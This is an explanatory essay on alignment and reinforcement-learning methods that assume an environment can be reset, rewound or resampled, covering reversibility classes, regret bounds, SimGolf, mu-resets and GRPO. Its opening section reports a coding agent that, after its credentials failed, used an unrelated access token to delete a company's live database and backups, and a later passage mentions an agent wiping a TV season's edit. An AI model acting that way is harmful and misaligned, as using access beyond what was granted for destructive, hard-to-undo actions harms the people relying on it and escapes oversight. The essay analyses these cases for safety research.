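# Alignment methods that assume the environment can be reset or resampled

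## Resetting, rewinding and resampling

Many methods for training, overseeing and testing AI systems rely on trying more than once from the same point. A developer draws several answers from a model and keeps the best. A tester runs an agent (an AI system that acts through tools, editing files or sending messages) through one task a hundred times to see how often it fails. A supervisor asks what would have happened if the agent had done something else. These methods all assume that something stays the same between tries. Often this is only the model, which is easy to copy because it is a file. In other cases it is part of the world, such as a database, a bank balance or what a customer knows, which is harder to restore.

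Alignment researchers have noticed this assumption before. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Shimi, 2022) lists "iteration", the premise that people can safely keep trying at a problem, among six assumptions that the field should examine. Shimi was concerned with catastrophes, where the first failure may leave no chance of a second try. Agents that do routine office work now face a milder version of this problem.

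### A deleted database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while the data were still missing. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for trying out changes. When its credentials failed, it looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held both the live data and the backups.

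The newest backup that Crane could use was three months old. PocketOS restored from it, and on Saturday morning customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything. On 27 April Crane reported that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the restoration as apparently complete. Abdelwahab wrote in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company keeps off-site disaster backups whether or not a customer sets up any.

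Both agent state and world state changed that Friday. *Agent state* is everything inside the AI system at a given moment: its weights (the numbers that training produced), its context (the text it is working from) and any stored memory. *World state* is everything outside the system that its actions can change, including what other people know. A developer could easily have restored the agent to its state before the deletion by cutting off the context at the point where the credentials failed. The same model would then have chosen again, but the volume would have stayed deleted. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) make the same distinction in *Revisable by Design*. They hold that a developer can always roll back an agent's "epistemic state" by truncating the context, but can only partly roll back the world.

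*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, observes that developers usually build and test agents as if each task ended in a clean slate. Many agents now carry preferences, task lists, credentials and lessons from one task to the next, and truncating the context leaves all of these in place. A developer who wants the earlier agent back has to copy the stored records as well. Restoring those records still does not undo the agent's outside actions, such as a half-completed purchase, because erasing the agent's note about the order does not cancel it.

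### The vocabulary of trying again

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns from rewards for what it does. A *state* is the situation at a given moment, which in this literature nearly always means the state of the world. An *action* is something the agent can do in that situation. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives each action a probability in each state. An *episode* is one stretch of activity from start to finish.

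Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard formal model. An episode starts in a state x₁ drawn from a fixed distribution. At each step h, the agent takes an action a_h and receives a reward r_h, and the world moves to a new state x_{h+1}, drawn from a distribution P(· | x_h, a_h) that depends only on the current state and action. The agent does not know P, so it has to experiment. A *rollout* is one complete run of an agent on a task, in which its actions really take effect.

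Two rollouts from the same starting state can end in very different states, because the policy may pick different actions in the same state and the environment may respond differently to the same action. Let Q(x, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state x and follows its policy afterwards. Learning from direct experience whether a was a better choice than b requires comparing Q(x, a) with Q(x, b), so the agent must visit x, or states similar enough to substitute for it, at least twice. Most of what follows is about how the agent can reach x a second time.

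### Five operations

Resetting, rewinding and resampling have very different requirements. The least demanding is *resampling*, which means drawing a new output from the model at the same agent state without letting any output take effect. In the PocketOS case, a developer could have stopped the agent when the credentials failed, asked for its next command twenty times, and read the twenty commands without running any of them. This requires a copy of the weights, the context and the stored memory, but not of the environment, because the outputs never affect it.

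To *reset* is to return the world state to a fixed starting point. This requires a copy of the starting state or a reliable way to rebuild it, such as a script that sets up a fresh staging environment. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2023) calls this "online access", meaning that the learner can go back to the beginning but otherwise can only move forward. The term also covers a weaker form, in which the learner gets a new random start of the same kind. With only a reset, an agent that failed at step 40 has to repeat the first 39 steps, and it may never reach the same state at step 40.

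*Rewinding* returns the world to an intermediate state that the agent reached earlier. Theorists call this kind of access a *local simulator*. It requires a full snapshot of the world at that point, which someone has to save before knowing whether it will be useful. For a video game, this means saving the simulator's memory. Yin and colleagues stored visited states and began many of their training runs from those whose value the agent was least sure of. With this method, many agents solved Deep Sea, an exploration puzzle on which agents limited to resets earned no reward, and a fairly simple agent beat human scores on the difficult Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Saving every visited state can take too much memory even in a simulator, so they discarded the oldest.

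Rewinding has limits as a way of learning. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) asked whether a local simulator could provably help learners that use large neural networks. Krishnamurthy and colleagues later proved that, even with such a simulator, one broad kind of learner can still need an impractical number of samples. This kind searches for the best policy in a given set, with no model of how valuable each state is.

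A stronger ability is to *query any state at will*, which means choosing any state and action, even a state that nobody has ever visited, and receiving a sample of the reward and the next state. This requires a system that can construct any requested state, which a collection of snapshots can't do. Yin and colleagues point out that for a robot arm, the learner would have to know which combinations of position and velocity are physically possible. Someone testing coding agents might want a state in which staging shares a volume with the live system, then one in which it doesn't, then one in which the token has narrower rights. Setting these up with a mock database would take an afternoon, but nobody can put the rental customers into any state they choose. The operations described so far are nested, since anyone who can query any state can also rewind to a visited one, and anyone who can rewind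 can also reset.

The last of these is the *counterfactual query*, a question about what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action, such as stopping to ask Crane about the credentials. A supervisor who can rewind could try that action and see the result. If the supervisor has to answer without acting, even in a copy, they need a model that predicts how the world would respond, including the people in it, and they will never see an outcome to check the prediction against. Even with rewinding, trying the other action gives a new draw from P, so it tells the supervisor what tends to happen. To find out what would have happened on that particular Friday, the supervisor would also have to hold that day's chance events fixed.

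### Four classes of action

How hard it is to reset or rewind the world depends on what the agent has done to it. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes:

- *Idempotent* actions leave the world as it was. Examples are reading a file or fetching a web page.
- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, as deleting a newly created file undoes its creation.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable. An agent can cancel a booking for a fee.
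- *Irreversible* actions have no remedy, or none at a tolerable price. Their examples include a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

By "idempotent", Zhai and colleagues mean a class of actions that do not change the world at all, and their examples fit this meaning. The name can be confusing because in computing, an operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Their formal condition matches the computing definition, so it also covers some actions that do change the world. Deleting a volume meets it, for example, because a second deletion has nothing left to delete.

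They credit the *saga pattern*, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced for databases in 1987. An ordinary database transaction either completes or leaves the data unchanged, but one that runs for hours would block other users. A saga splits the long job into short steps and pairs each step with another that compensates for it. If the fifth step fails, the system runs the compensations for the fourth, third, second and first. *POLAR* (2026), a study of risk prevention for tool-using agents, starts from a stricter notion used in automated planning, where an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. A purchase that can only be refunded minus a fee fails that test, and the compensable class covers such cases.

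Zhai and colleagues argue that the classes limit how well any agent can adapt when its user changes their mind, since even a better planner cannot unsend an email. In their experiment, simulated users revised a request after the agent had already acted on it. One method undid only the work from the earliest conflicting action onward, and another undid everything and started over. The two scored about the same for quality (3.07 and 3.17 on a five-point scale), but the selective method discarded 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for the full restart. However, the tools were simulated and already labeled by class. With real tools, someone has to decide which class each action belongs to, and that decision creates problems.

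### Hard cases

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested undo procedures for agents' tools. They count a state as exactly restorable only if there is a full record of it, whoever is to restore it already has the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. A deleted file may therefore not be exactly restorable even if it has a backup. PocketOS met only the first condition. Crane could not write the data back because only Railway could reach the off-site copy, and by the time Railway restored it, the rental firms had spent a weekend working around the gap.

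Even a private file can be hard to restore safely if a colleague edits it after the agent does. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's later work every time. A merge that accounted for the later edits could remove the agent's change and keep the colleague's, as long as the two had not changed the same line.

Zhai and colleagues class an email that someone has already read as compensable, since the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. Which label fits seems to depend on what the email contained. A correction fixes a wrong meeting time, and a new password replaces a leaked one. No similar step will repair the leak of a medical record, so "irreversible" is the right label in that case.

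Railway's documentation page *Backups* describes a daily schedule that copies a volume every 24 hours, so a shop that restores its database in the evening can lose a day of orders. The restored database is intact, but customers still hold their confirmations, and their money has left their accounts. The restore rewinds only the database, so it combines yesterday's records with today's world, a state that never existed before. PocketOS had the same problem with a three-month gap. The payment company Stripe went on billing newer customers who had no accounts in the restored database. Crane expected the reconciliation to take weeks.

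An environment is hardest to reset when it includes a person who remembers the first attempt. Suppose an agent offers a supplier too high a price. The developer can restore every file and memory record and run the negotiation again, but the supplier now knows what the company is willing to pay. Switching to a different supplier is enough for some purposes, but it is a reset only in the weak sense of a new start of the same kind. The same goes for human testers and judges who have already watched the agent once.

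### Who restores, at what cost and how soon

An action's class therefore also depends on who is trying to reverse it and how soon it must be reversed. The PocketOS deletion was irreversible for Crane on Saturday but had turned out by Monday to be reversible for Railway. In the meantime, other people had to do a weekend of emergency work, and Monday was too late for a traveller at a rental counter on Saturday morning. Waghmare and Sufi's fifth class, "hard to recover", covers cases where restoration needs another person or an outside process, and it fits the episode better than any of the four.

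Railway then changed its software, which moved this kind of deletion into a different class. Before the incident, a deletion requested through the company's programming interface took effect at once, while the same deletion made through its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Now both can be undone for 48 hours, so the customer can reverse the agent's command during that time and depends on someone else's backups only afterwards.

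Whether lost data can be recovered can depend on such details, as another Railway customer found. In the 2026 support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes losing data to a command that deletes tables inside a database but leaves the volume in place. One reply said Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made backups, and another said the safeguards in the PocketOS case did not apply. A deadline alone can also prevent recovery, because editors can't redo months of work in a few weeks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season in October 2026, weeks before its release.

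The same dependence applies to very small actions. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text and then reopened them. The versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested restored text in a plain box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in a rich editor. The label "closing a tab is reversible" would therefore be true or false depending on the browser and the web page. As a modest remedy, *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, proposes showing the user which effects the system cannot undo before a rollback begins.

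For several alignment methods, the operation they need changes as soon as the model's outputs take effect in the world:

| Method | What it does | Operation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score | Resampling; a reset before each try if the tries are rollouts |
| Group training | Compares several attempts at one task and trains the model towards the better ones | Resampling for written answers; a reset to the same start for tasks with tools |
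| Debate | Has two copies of a model argue before a judge | Resampling, from a saved agent state if the debaters question an earlier copy |
| Counterfactual oracle | Predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction | A counterfactual query |
| Repeated tests | Runs an agent through one situation many times to estimate how often it fails | A reset before each run; a rewind if runs begin midway; a query of any state if testers invent the situation |

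## Why learning guarantees assume that mistakes can be undone

Learning theorists can prove that certain agents will do well by trial and error, even in an environment they know nothing about. The proofs usually put an upper bound on *regret*, the reward that a reference policy would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. Nearly all of these proofs assume that the agent can recover from a mistake, either because the environment resets at the end of each episode or because some path leads out of the bad state. Without such an assumption, the guarantee fails even in an example with two actions.

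### What a guarantee promises

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define regret for a learner that runs once and never starts over. Let ρ* be the average reward per step that the best policy would earn in the long run, and let r_t be the reward that the learner receives at step t. After T steps,

Regret(T) = Tρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

Regret includes everything the agent loses while it is learning, so losses from a terrible start still add to it even if the agent ends up with an excellent policy.

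A learner is *no-regret* if its expected regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, in every environment of some stated class. Theorists call this sublinear growth and write it as o(T). The average loss per step, Regret(T)/T, then goes to zero. If regret grows like √T, for example, the learner has lost about 100 units of reward after 10,000 steps and about 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The definition covers every environment in the class because the learner doesn't know which one it is in.

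Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) object in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the goal of good average performance assumes no catastrophe can happen, since it allows a learner any number of serious mistakes as long as the average comes out right. Rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, so a single bad step can lose at most one unit of reward, and a single mistake can spoil the average only if its damage lasts.

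### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which.

Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step, Hell gives 0, and the first step gives 0. In one possible world action 1 leads to Heaven, and in the other action 2 does. The agent has no observations before it acts, so it must choose action 1 with the same probability p in both worlds. Its expected regret relative to a reference policy that goes to Heaven is (1 − p)(T − 1) in the first world and p(T − 1) in the second. These add up to T − 1, so in at least one world the expected regret is (T − 1)/2 or more, a bound that grows linearly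 with T. A better algorithm or a faster computer can't lower this bound, because the agent learns which world it is in only after making a choice it can't undo.

An agent can avoid Hell by leaving strange actions alone, but it can't guarantee low regret both when an untried action leads to Heaven and when it leads to Hell. Suppose the agent also has a safe action that gives a reward of ½ per step, and there is one untried action. If the agent waits τ of its T steps before trying that action, its regret is about τ/2 if the action leads to Heaven and about (T − τ)/2 if it leads to Hell. The two regrets add up to about T/2 for any τ, including τ = T, where the agent never tries the action. One of them must therefore be at least about T/4.

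Any positive result therefore needs an extra assumption. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can consult a mentor. Other researchers assume that it has knowledge in advance, such as a list of the actions that cause a catastrophe or a policy known to be safe, although Plaut and colleagues note that the work relying on a known safe policy also resets the agent periodically. By far the most common assumption is that the agent can recover from any error.

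### Assuming that the world comes back

The simplest form of this assumption is an episodic reset. If the world returns to its starting state every H steps, the agent can be stuck in Hell for at most H steps at a time. It picks an action in the first episode, sees where it leads, and chooses correctly from then on, so its total regret never exceeds H, however many episodes follow.

Jaksch and colleagues have no resets. They assume instead that the environment is *communicating*, which means that from any state the agent has some way of reaching any other. They measure how hard this is by the *diameter*:

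D = max over pairs s ≠ s′ of (min over policies π of the expected number of steps from s to s′ under π).

The diameter D is the average number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another by the best route, for the pair of states where this takes longest. Exploring may take the agent into a bad part of the environment, and it may then need up to D steps on average to get back to a good part, so D is roughly the number of steps that one mistake can lose.

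The UCRL2 algorithm is optimistic. From the environments consistent with its data so far, it picks the one that offers the highest achievable reward and follows the best policy for it. If the real environment is worse than the one it picked, the agent learns from the result and can return to earlier states. In Heaven or Hell, the same optimism would lead it to take an untried action that it might not be able to undo.

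For an environment with S states, A actions and diameter D, Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better in every case. For any learner, there is an environment with S states, A actions and diameter D in which its expected regret after T steps is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT). Worst-case regret therefore grows with the diameter for every algorithm, not just UCRL2.

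The upper bound is also very loose for short runs. Regret can never exceed T, so the bound is informative only once it drops below T. With 20 states, 5 actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.05, that takes about 5.9 billion steps. With a diameter of 100, it takes about 700 billion. These are worst-case figures with a loose constant, and later work has tightened them. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) reduces the growth to √(DΓSAT), up to logarithmic factors, where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) removes the factor Γ with a different algorithm, and so matches the lower bound apart from logarithms. Both still require a finite diameter, as does *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision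 processes* (2025), where one bound on the unavoidable long-run regret grows with the cube of the diameter.

A trap makes the diameter infinite, so the bound no longer limits regret. Strictly, an environment is communicating only if the agent can get from any state to any other. Very few real environments meet this definition, because an agent can't, for example, return to a state in which the customer has not yet seen its mistake. But regret depends on whether the agent can get back to an equally rewarding state, even if it is a different one.

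States that the agent can never enter cause a milder problem than traps. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) studies a family of environments with a parameter ε. When ε is positive, the best policy earns an average of 1 per step and the diameter is 1/ε. When ε is zero, the best average is ½ and the diameter is infinite. A learner that has not yet found the better reward can't tell whether ε is tiny or zero, so it has to keep looking. Without prior knowledge, a learner that is efficient across the family cannot achieve logarithmic regret when ε is zero, though it may still achieve regret of order √T, which is sublinear. The agent loses reward while it searches for a state it can't reach, but it can always stop searching, whereas it can't leave a trap.

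Jaksch and colleagues even allow the environment to change a limited number of times. They handle these changes by restarting UCRL2 on a schedule, which discards what it has learned but leaves the environment in its current state. The proof works because the diameter stays bounded after every change, so the restarted learner never begins in a state it can't recover from.

### Measuring regret from where the agent ends up

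Another way to obtain a guarantee is to change the definition of regret. Regret can be based on what the reference policy would have earned in the states the agent actually reached, rather than what it would have earned from the beginning. All of the agent's past errors then affect the reference policy too.

Under this definition, an agent in Hell has no regret, because every action there gives a reward of 0 and the reference policy can do no better. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent therefore counts as successful. In their own definition, the agent and the mentor start from the same state and run separately. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the regret is T − 1.

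They also show how the two definitions are related. Let M be what the mentor earns on its own path, L what the learner earns on its path, and X what the mentor's choices would earn in the states on the learner's path, adding up only the immediate rewards. Then

M − L = (M − X) + (X − L).

The first bracket measures how much worse the agent's situation has become, and the second measures how poor its choices are given that situation. In Hell the first is T − 1 and the second is 0, so a guarantee that covers only the second leaves out the entire loss.

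Jaksch and colleagues had noticed the same gap in earlier work that compared rewards along the learner's own trajectory. If a learner cares only about its next reward, a policy that always takes the largest immediate payoff has zero regret by that measure, even if it never reaches the states with good payoffs. How regret is defined hardly matters for an agent whose actions have no lasting effects. For the PocketOS agent, it would determine whether the deletion counted at all, since an agent that behaved perfectly after wiping the volume could have zero regret from the next step onward.

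### Why trying everything ends badly

*Asymptotic optimality*, a related definition, requires only that the agent eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. This is a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent meeting it will still end up destroyed or incapacitated.

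Let h be the agent's history so far, V*(h) the best value achievable from that point, and V^π(h) the value of the agent's policy π. Value is a weighted average of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if V*(h) − V^π(h) goes to zero with probability 1 in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This enormous class includes environments that never restart, never repeat a state and change their rules over time. An agent that has fallen into a trap meets the definition easily, because V* is low there too, and Cohen and colleagues remark that it is "(finally) acting optimally".

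The theorem also requires the "No Heaven" assumption, which rules out near-maximal reward forever in the true environment. Under these conditions, for any event, the probability is 1 that it either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of bringing it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which the paper calls "incapacitated".

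The proof relies on a lemma called "Try Everything". Suppose the agent has tried some course of action 50 times, always with poor results, and gives it up. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the 51st attempt and gives the maximum reward forever after. Everything the agent has seen fits this environment as well as the true one. If the agent never makes the 51st attempt, it is not optimal in that environment, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The same argument applies after any number of attempts. The agent must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often, including the dangerous ones, provided the opportunity keeps coming up. If one of these has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 37%, and the chance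 of surviving 10,000 is below 0.005%.

A weaker form of asymptotic optimality, in which only the average shortfall must approach zero, leads to nearly the same conclusion. Cohen and colleagues add that the three best-known agents with either property would be destroyed or incapacitated even without the No Heaven assumption.

The theorem's significance depends largely on what "incapacitated" means. A chess program can't destroy itself by playing chess, so it counts as incapacitated even though it has lost nothing, as Cohen and colleagues concede. They argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, being unable to reach any destructive state would mean a huge loss of ability. That seems right for a pilot but less clear for a software agent with carefully limited permissions. The theorem also doesn't specify when the agent would be destroyed or incapacitated, and no practical system attains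 asymptotic optimality over all computable environments. The theorem does rule out adopting that ideal as a goal for an agent that cannot start over.

The alternative is to stop exploring at some point and accept that one may have missed something. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses by comparing expected values. Action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 either gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or always gives 0. The agent initially gives these two possibilities equal probability. A reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. At the start, trying action 1 once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for action 0, so the agent should try it. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that action 1 will ever give a reward has dropped to 1 in 103. Another attempt is now worth at most about 0.455, so the agent sensibly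 gives up, though it may miss the higher reward. One of the researchers made the same choice as a child, when he wondered whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly and never tried it.

### What rewinding adds

An agent that can rewind solves Heaven or Hell in two trials. It takes one action, records what happens, goes back and takes the other. Resetting to the start would work just as well here, because the choice is the agent's first. A local simulator, which can return the agent to any state it has already visited, has an advantage in large environments, where a learner that can only start over may never see the same state twice.

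Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin analyze part of this advantage in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*. They consider learners that search through a set of candidate value functions. Each candidate g predicts the total future reward for every state and action. If a candidate is correct, its prediction for the present equals the average, over everything that might happen next, of the immediate reward plus its prediction for the best action in the following state. A candidate's *Bellman error* is the gap between its prediction and this average, and the learner looks for a candidate whose squared Bellman error is small everywhere.

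The trouble is that the learner sees only one of the things that might have happened. Suppose an action leads to a payoff of +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the candidate predicts 0. The prediction is exactly right, and the true expected error is 0. Yet the learner observes either +1 or −1, and the squared error is 1 both times. More data of the same kind does not help, because the average of many ones is still one. In general, if Y is the observed outcome and g the prediction,

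E[(g − Y)²] = (g − E[Y])² + Var(Y).

The first term on the right is the quantity the learner is meant to estimate. The second is randomness in the world, which is unrelated to whether the prediction is correct.

If the learner can return to the same state and repeat the action, it gets two independent outcomes, Y₁ and Y₂, and can multiply the two errors instead of squaring one. The product (0 − Y₁)(0 − Y₂) is +1 when the outcomes agree and −1 when they differ, so it averages 0, the correct value. Researchers call the need for two independent samples from the same state the *double-sampling problem*.

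The error raises some candidates' scores more than others because Y contains the candidate's own prediction for the next state. Suppose that the action leads to one of two equally likely states, which then give rewards of +1 and −1, and that a candidate values these states at +c and −c. The correct value of c is 1. With single samples, the squared error is c² at the first step and (1 − c)² at the second, so the total is smallest at c = ½. The learner would settle on values half their true size, however much data it had, because that candidate's predictions vary less between the two states. With the true squared errors, the first term is 0 and the minimum is at c = 1.

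SimGolf, the algorithm in *The Power of Resets*, extends the idea from two samples to many. At each state and action along an episode, it draws K independent next states and averages their estimated values before squaring, which reduces the false error in the example from 1 to 1/K. An earlier algorithm, GOLF, avoids rewinding by correcting for the randomness mathematically, but the correction works only if the set of candidates is *Bellman complete*, meaning that looking one step ahead with any candidate in the set gives a function that is also in the set. SimGolf only needs the set to contain the correct value function.

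With that much weaker requirement, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin prove that SimGolf finds a policy within ε of the best, using a number of samples proportional to

H⁵ · C² · log(|Q|/δ) / ε⁴,

up to logarithmic factors. H is the length of an episode, |Q| the number of candidates and δ the allowed chance of failure. C measures *coverability*: it is small if a single distribution over states and actions could cover everything that any policy is likely to visit. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 16, so this is hardly cheap, but the number of possible states does not appear in it at all.

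Exogenous block environments are one problem that rewinding makes solvable. An example is a robot whose camera shows its own arm and also a busy street through the window. Only the arm responds to the robot's actions, but the street fills most of the image and has patterns of its own. Earlier methods needed either the controllable part to be free of randomness or the image to split neatly into the two parts, but SimGolf needs neither. Rewinding is necessary only during training.

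SimGolf would take an impractical amount of computation, so the same paper offers a second algorithm, RVFS, which is efficient under stronger assumptions. The paper does not prove that rewinding is necessary, but it conjectures, by analogy with known results on learning from fixed data, that learners limited to resets cannot match SimGolf's result under the same assumptions.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

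Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that a learner that only searches a set of policies can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of steps, H, even if it can query any state at will, which is more access than a local simulator gives. Their hard cases resemble a combination lock. At each step there are two actions, and only one sequence of H actions opens the lock. There are 2^H sequences, which is more than a billion for 30 steps. Every observation looks new, so the learner can't tell whether its actions so far are correct. Being able to query any state doesn't solve this, because the learner doesn't know which states are worth querying.

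Krishnamurthy and colleagues then consider a different kind of help, in which the learner is given a distribution, μ, of useful starting states. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this among the standard forms of access and calls it *μ-resets*. A tester does something similar by setting up a range of half-finished tasks for an agent to continue. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that μ-resets are not enough on their own either. Combining them with a local simulator works, at least in environments where a small number of hidden states generates all the observations. The supplied states include ones the learner would never have found. By rewinding to each state and running it forward repeatedly, the learner can work out which ones behave alike and build a small model that predicts how well each policy would do.

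Their proof for μ-resets alone relied on the best policy being absent from the learner's set, which left open whether including it would help. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets*, settled the question with the help of GPT-5.6 Pro. The answer depends on how well the starting states cover the environment. Even if no policy reaches any state more than four times as often as the supplied distribution does, the learner may still need a number of samples exponential in H.

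The exponent falls from order H to order √H under a stricter condition: no single action, from any state, makes any next state more than a fixed multiple as likely as it is under μ. Li's algorithm learns the task backwards in blocks. Within a block it acts at random, which becomes exponentially less efficient as the block gets longer. Errors can multiply at each boundary between blocks, which favours having fewer blocks. Blocks of length √H balance these two effects. For a task of 100 steps, the exponent is on the order of 10 instead of 100. Li proves that the dependence on √H is unavoidable.

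For a model that only writes text, most of this access is easy to get. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) treats each piece of text the model adds as an action, and the prompt and all the text so far as the state. The model can return to an earlier state by being given the prompt and the partial text again, so assuming a local simulator adds no extra requirement. The next state is also certain, because adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text. Neither property is guaranteed when a tool carries out some of the text as a command, as happened at PocketOS.

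## Training and choosing by several attempts from one starting point

Developers often improve a language model by having it attempt the same task several times and comparing the results. The comparison is fair only if every attempt starts from the same state, which is much harder to arrange for an agent that acts through tools than for a model that only writes.

### Scoring a group of attempts

The best-known method of this kind is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes it as the dominant family of reinforcement-learning methods for fine-tuning language models. One round of training goes as follows:

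1. The model makes G attempts at one prompt.
2. A program or another model gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. This gives each attempt its *advantage*.
4. The trainer adjusts the model's weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

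As *RePO* (2025) writes it, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G).

If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first attempt succeeds, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one.

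In a group of one, the mean is the attempt's own reward, so subtracting it leaves zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and trainers usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. The advantage is therefore zero however good or bad the attempt was, and the model learns nothing from it.

Larger groups have the same problem whenever all their rewards are equal. If the model succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group get the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is under 1% when p is 0.5 but 43% when p is 0.9. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) trained a model with GRPO on hard math problems and found that the share of attempts in groups with equal rewards rose from roughly 60% to over 80%. A trainer can keep sampling until the group contains both a success and a failure, but with a success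 rate of 10% this takes about ten attempts on average.

Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences when the rewards are almost equal. Suppose all four attempts solve the task, but one loses a hundredth of a point for being long-winded. After the division, its advantage is about −1.73, the same as if it had failed the task. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for leaving out the division when training the company's coding model.

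For agents, the attempts in a group have to share the starting state of the environment as well as the prompt. *ROSE* (2026), which describes a training system for agents, gives every environment in a group the same initial state. If a developer instead ran four attempts at a bug fix one after another on a single live system, and the first attempt fixed the bug, the other three would have nothing left to fix. Their rewards would depend on the order in which they ran, and the group mean would no longer measure how hard the task was.

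Cursor, the maker of the programming tool that PocketOS was using when it lost its database, avoids this by running the attempts in virtual machines, simulated computers with their own files and memory. Its platform can copy a running machine, including its memory, and manages hundreds of thousands of machines in a cluster. It filters their internet traffic to limit any effect on the outside world. The company also runs a separate copy of its own servers for the tools that depend on them. It takes all this engineering to give a coding agent the fresh start that a text-only model gets by rereading its prompt.

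Groups are also slow, because the trainer can't compute the mean until the last attempt has finished. *Selective Rollout* puts a typical agent rollout at 20 to 30 steps, which takes minutes. In a simulation by Xu and Ding, most attempts finished within 133 seconds, but the trainer had to wait 508 seconds for the slowest one.

### Preference pairs and midpoints

Developers can also turn several attempts into a *preference pair*, a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each request, scored them with a reward model, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.

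They then trained on the pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO). Let x be the prompt, y⁺ the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. Let π be the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy from before training. DPO increases

log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)].

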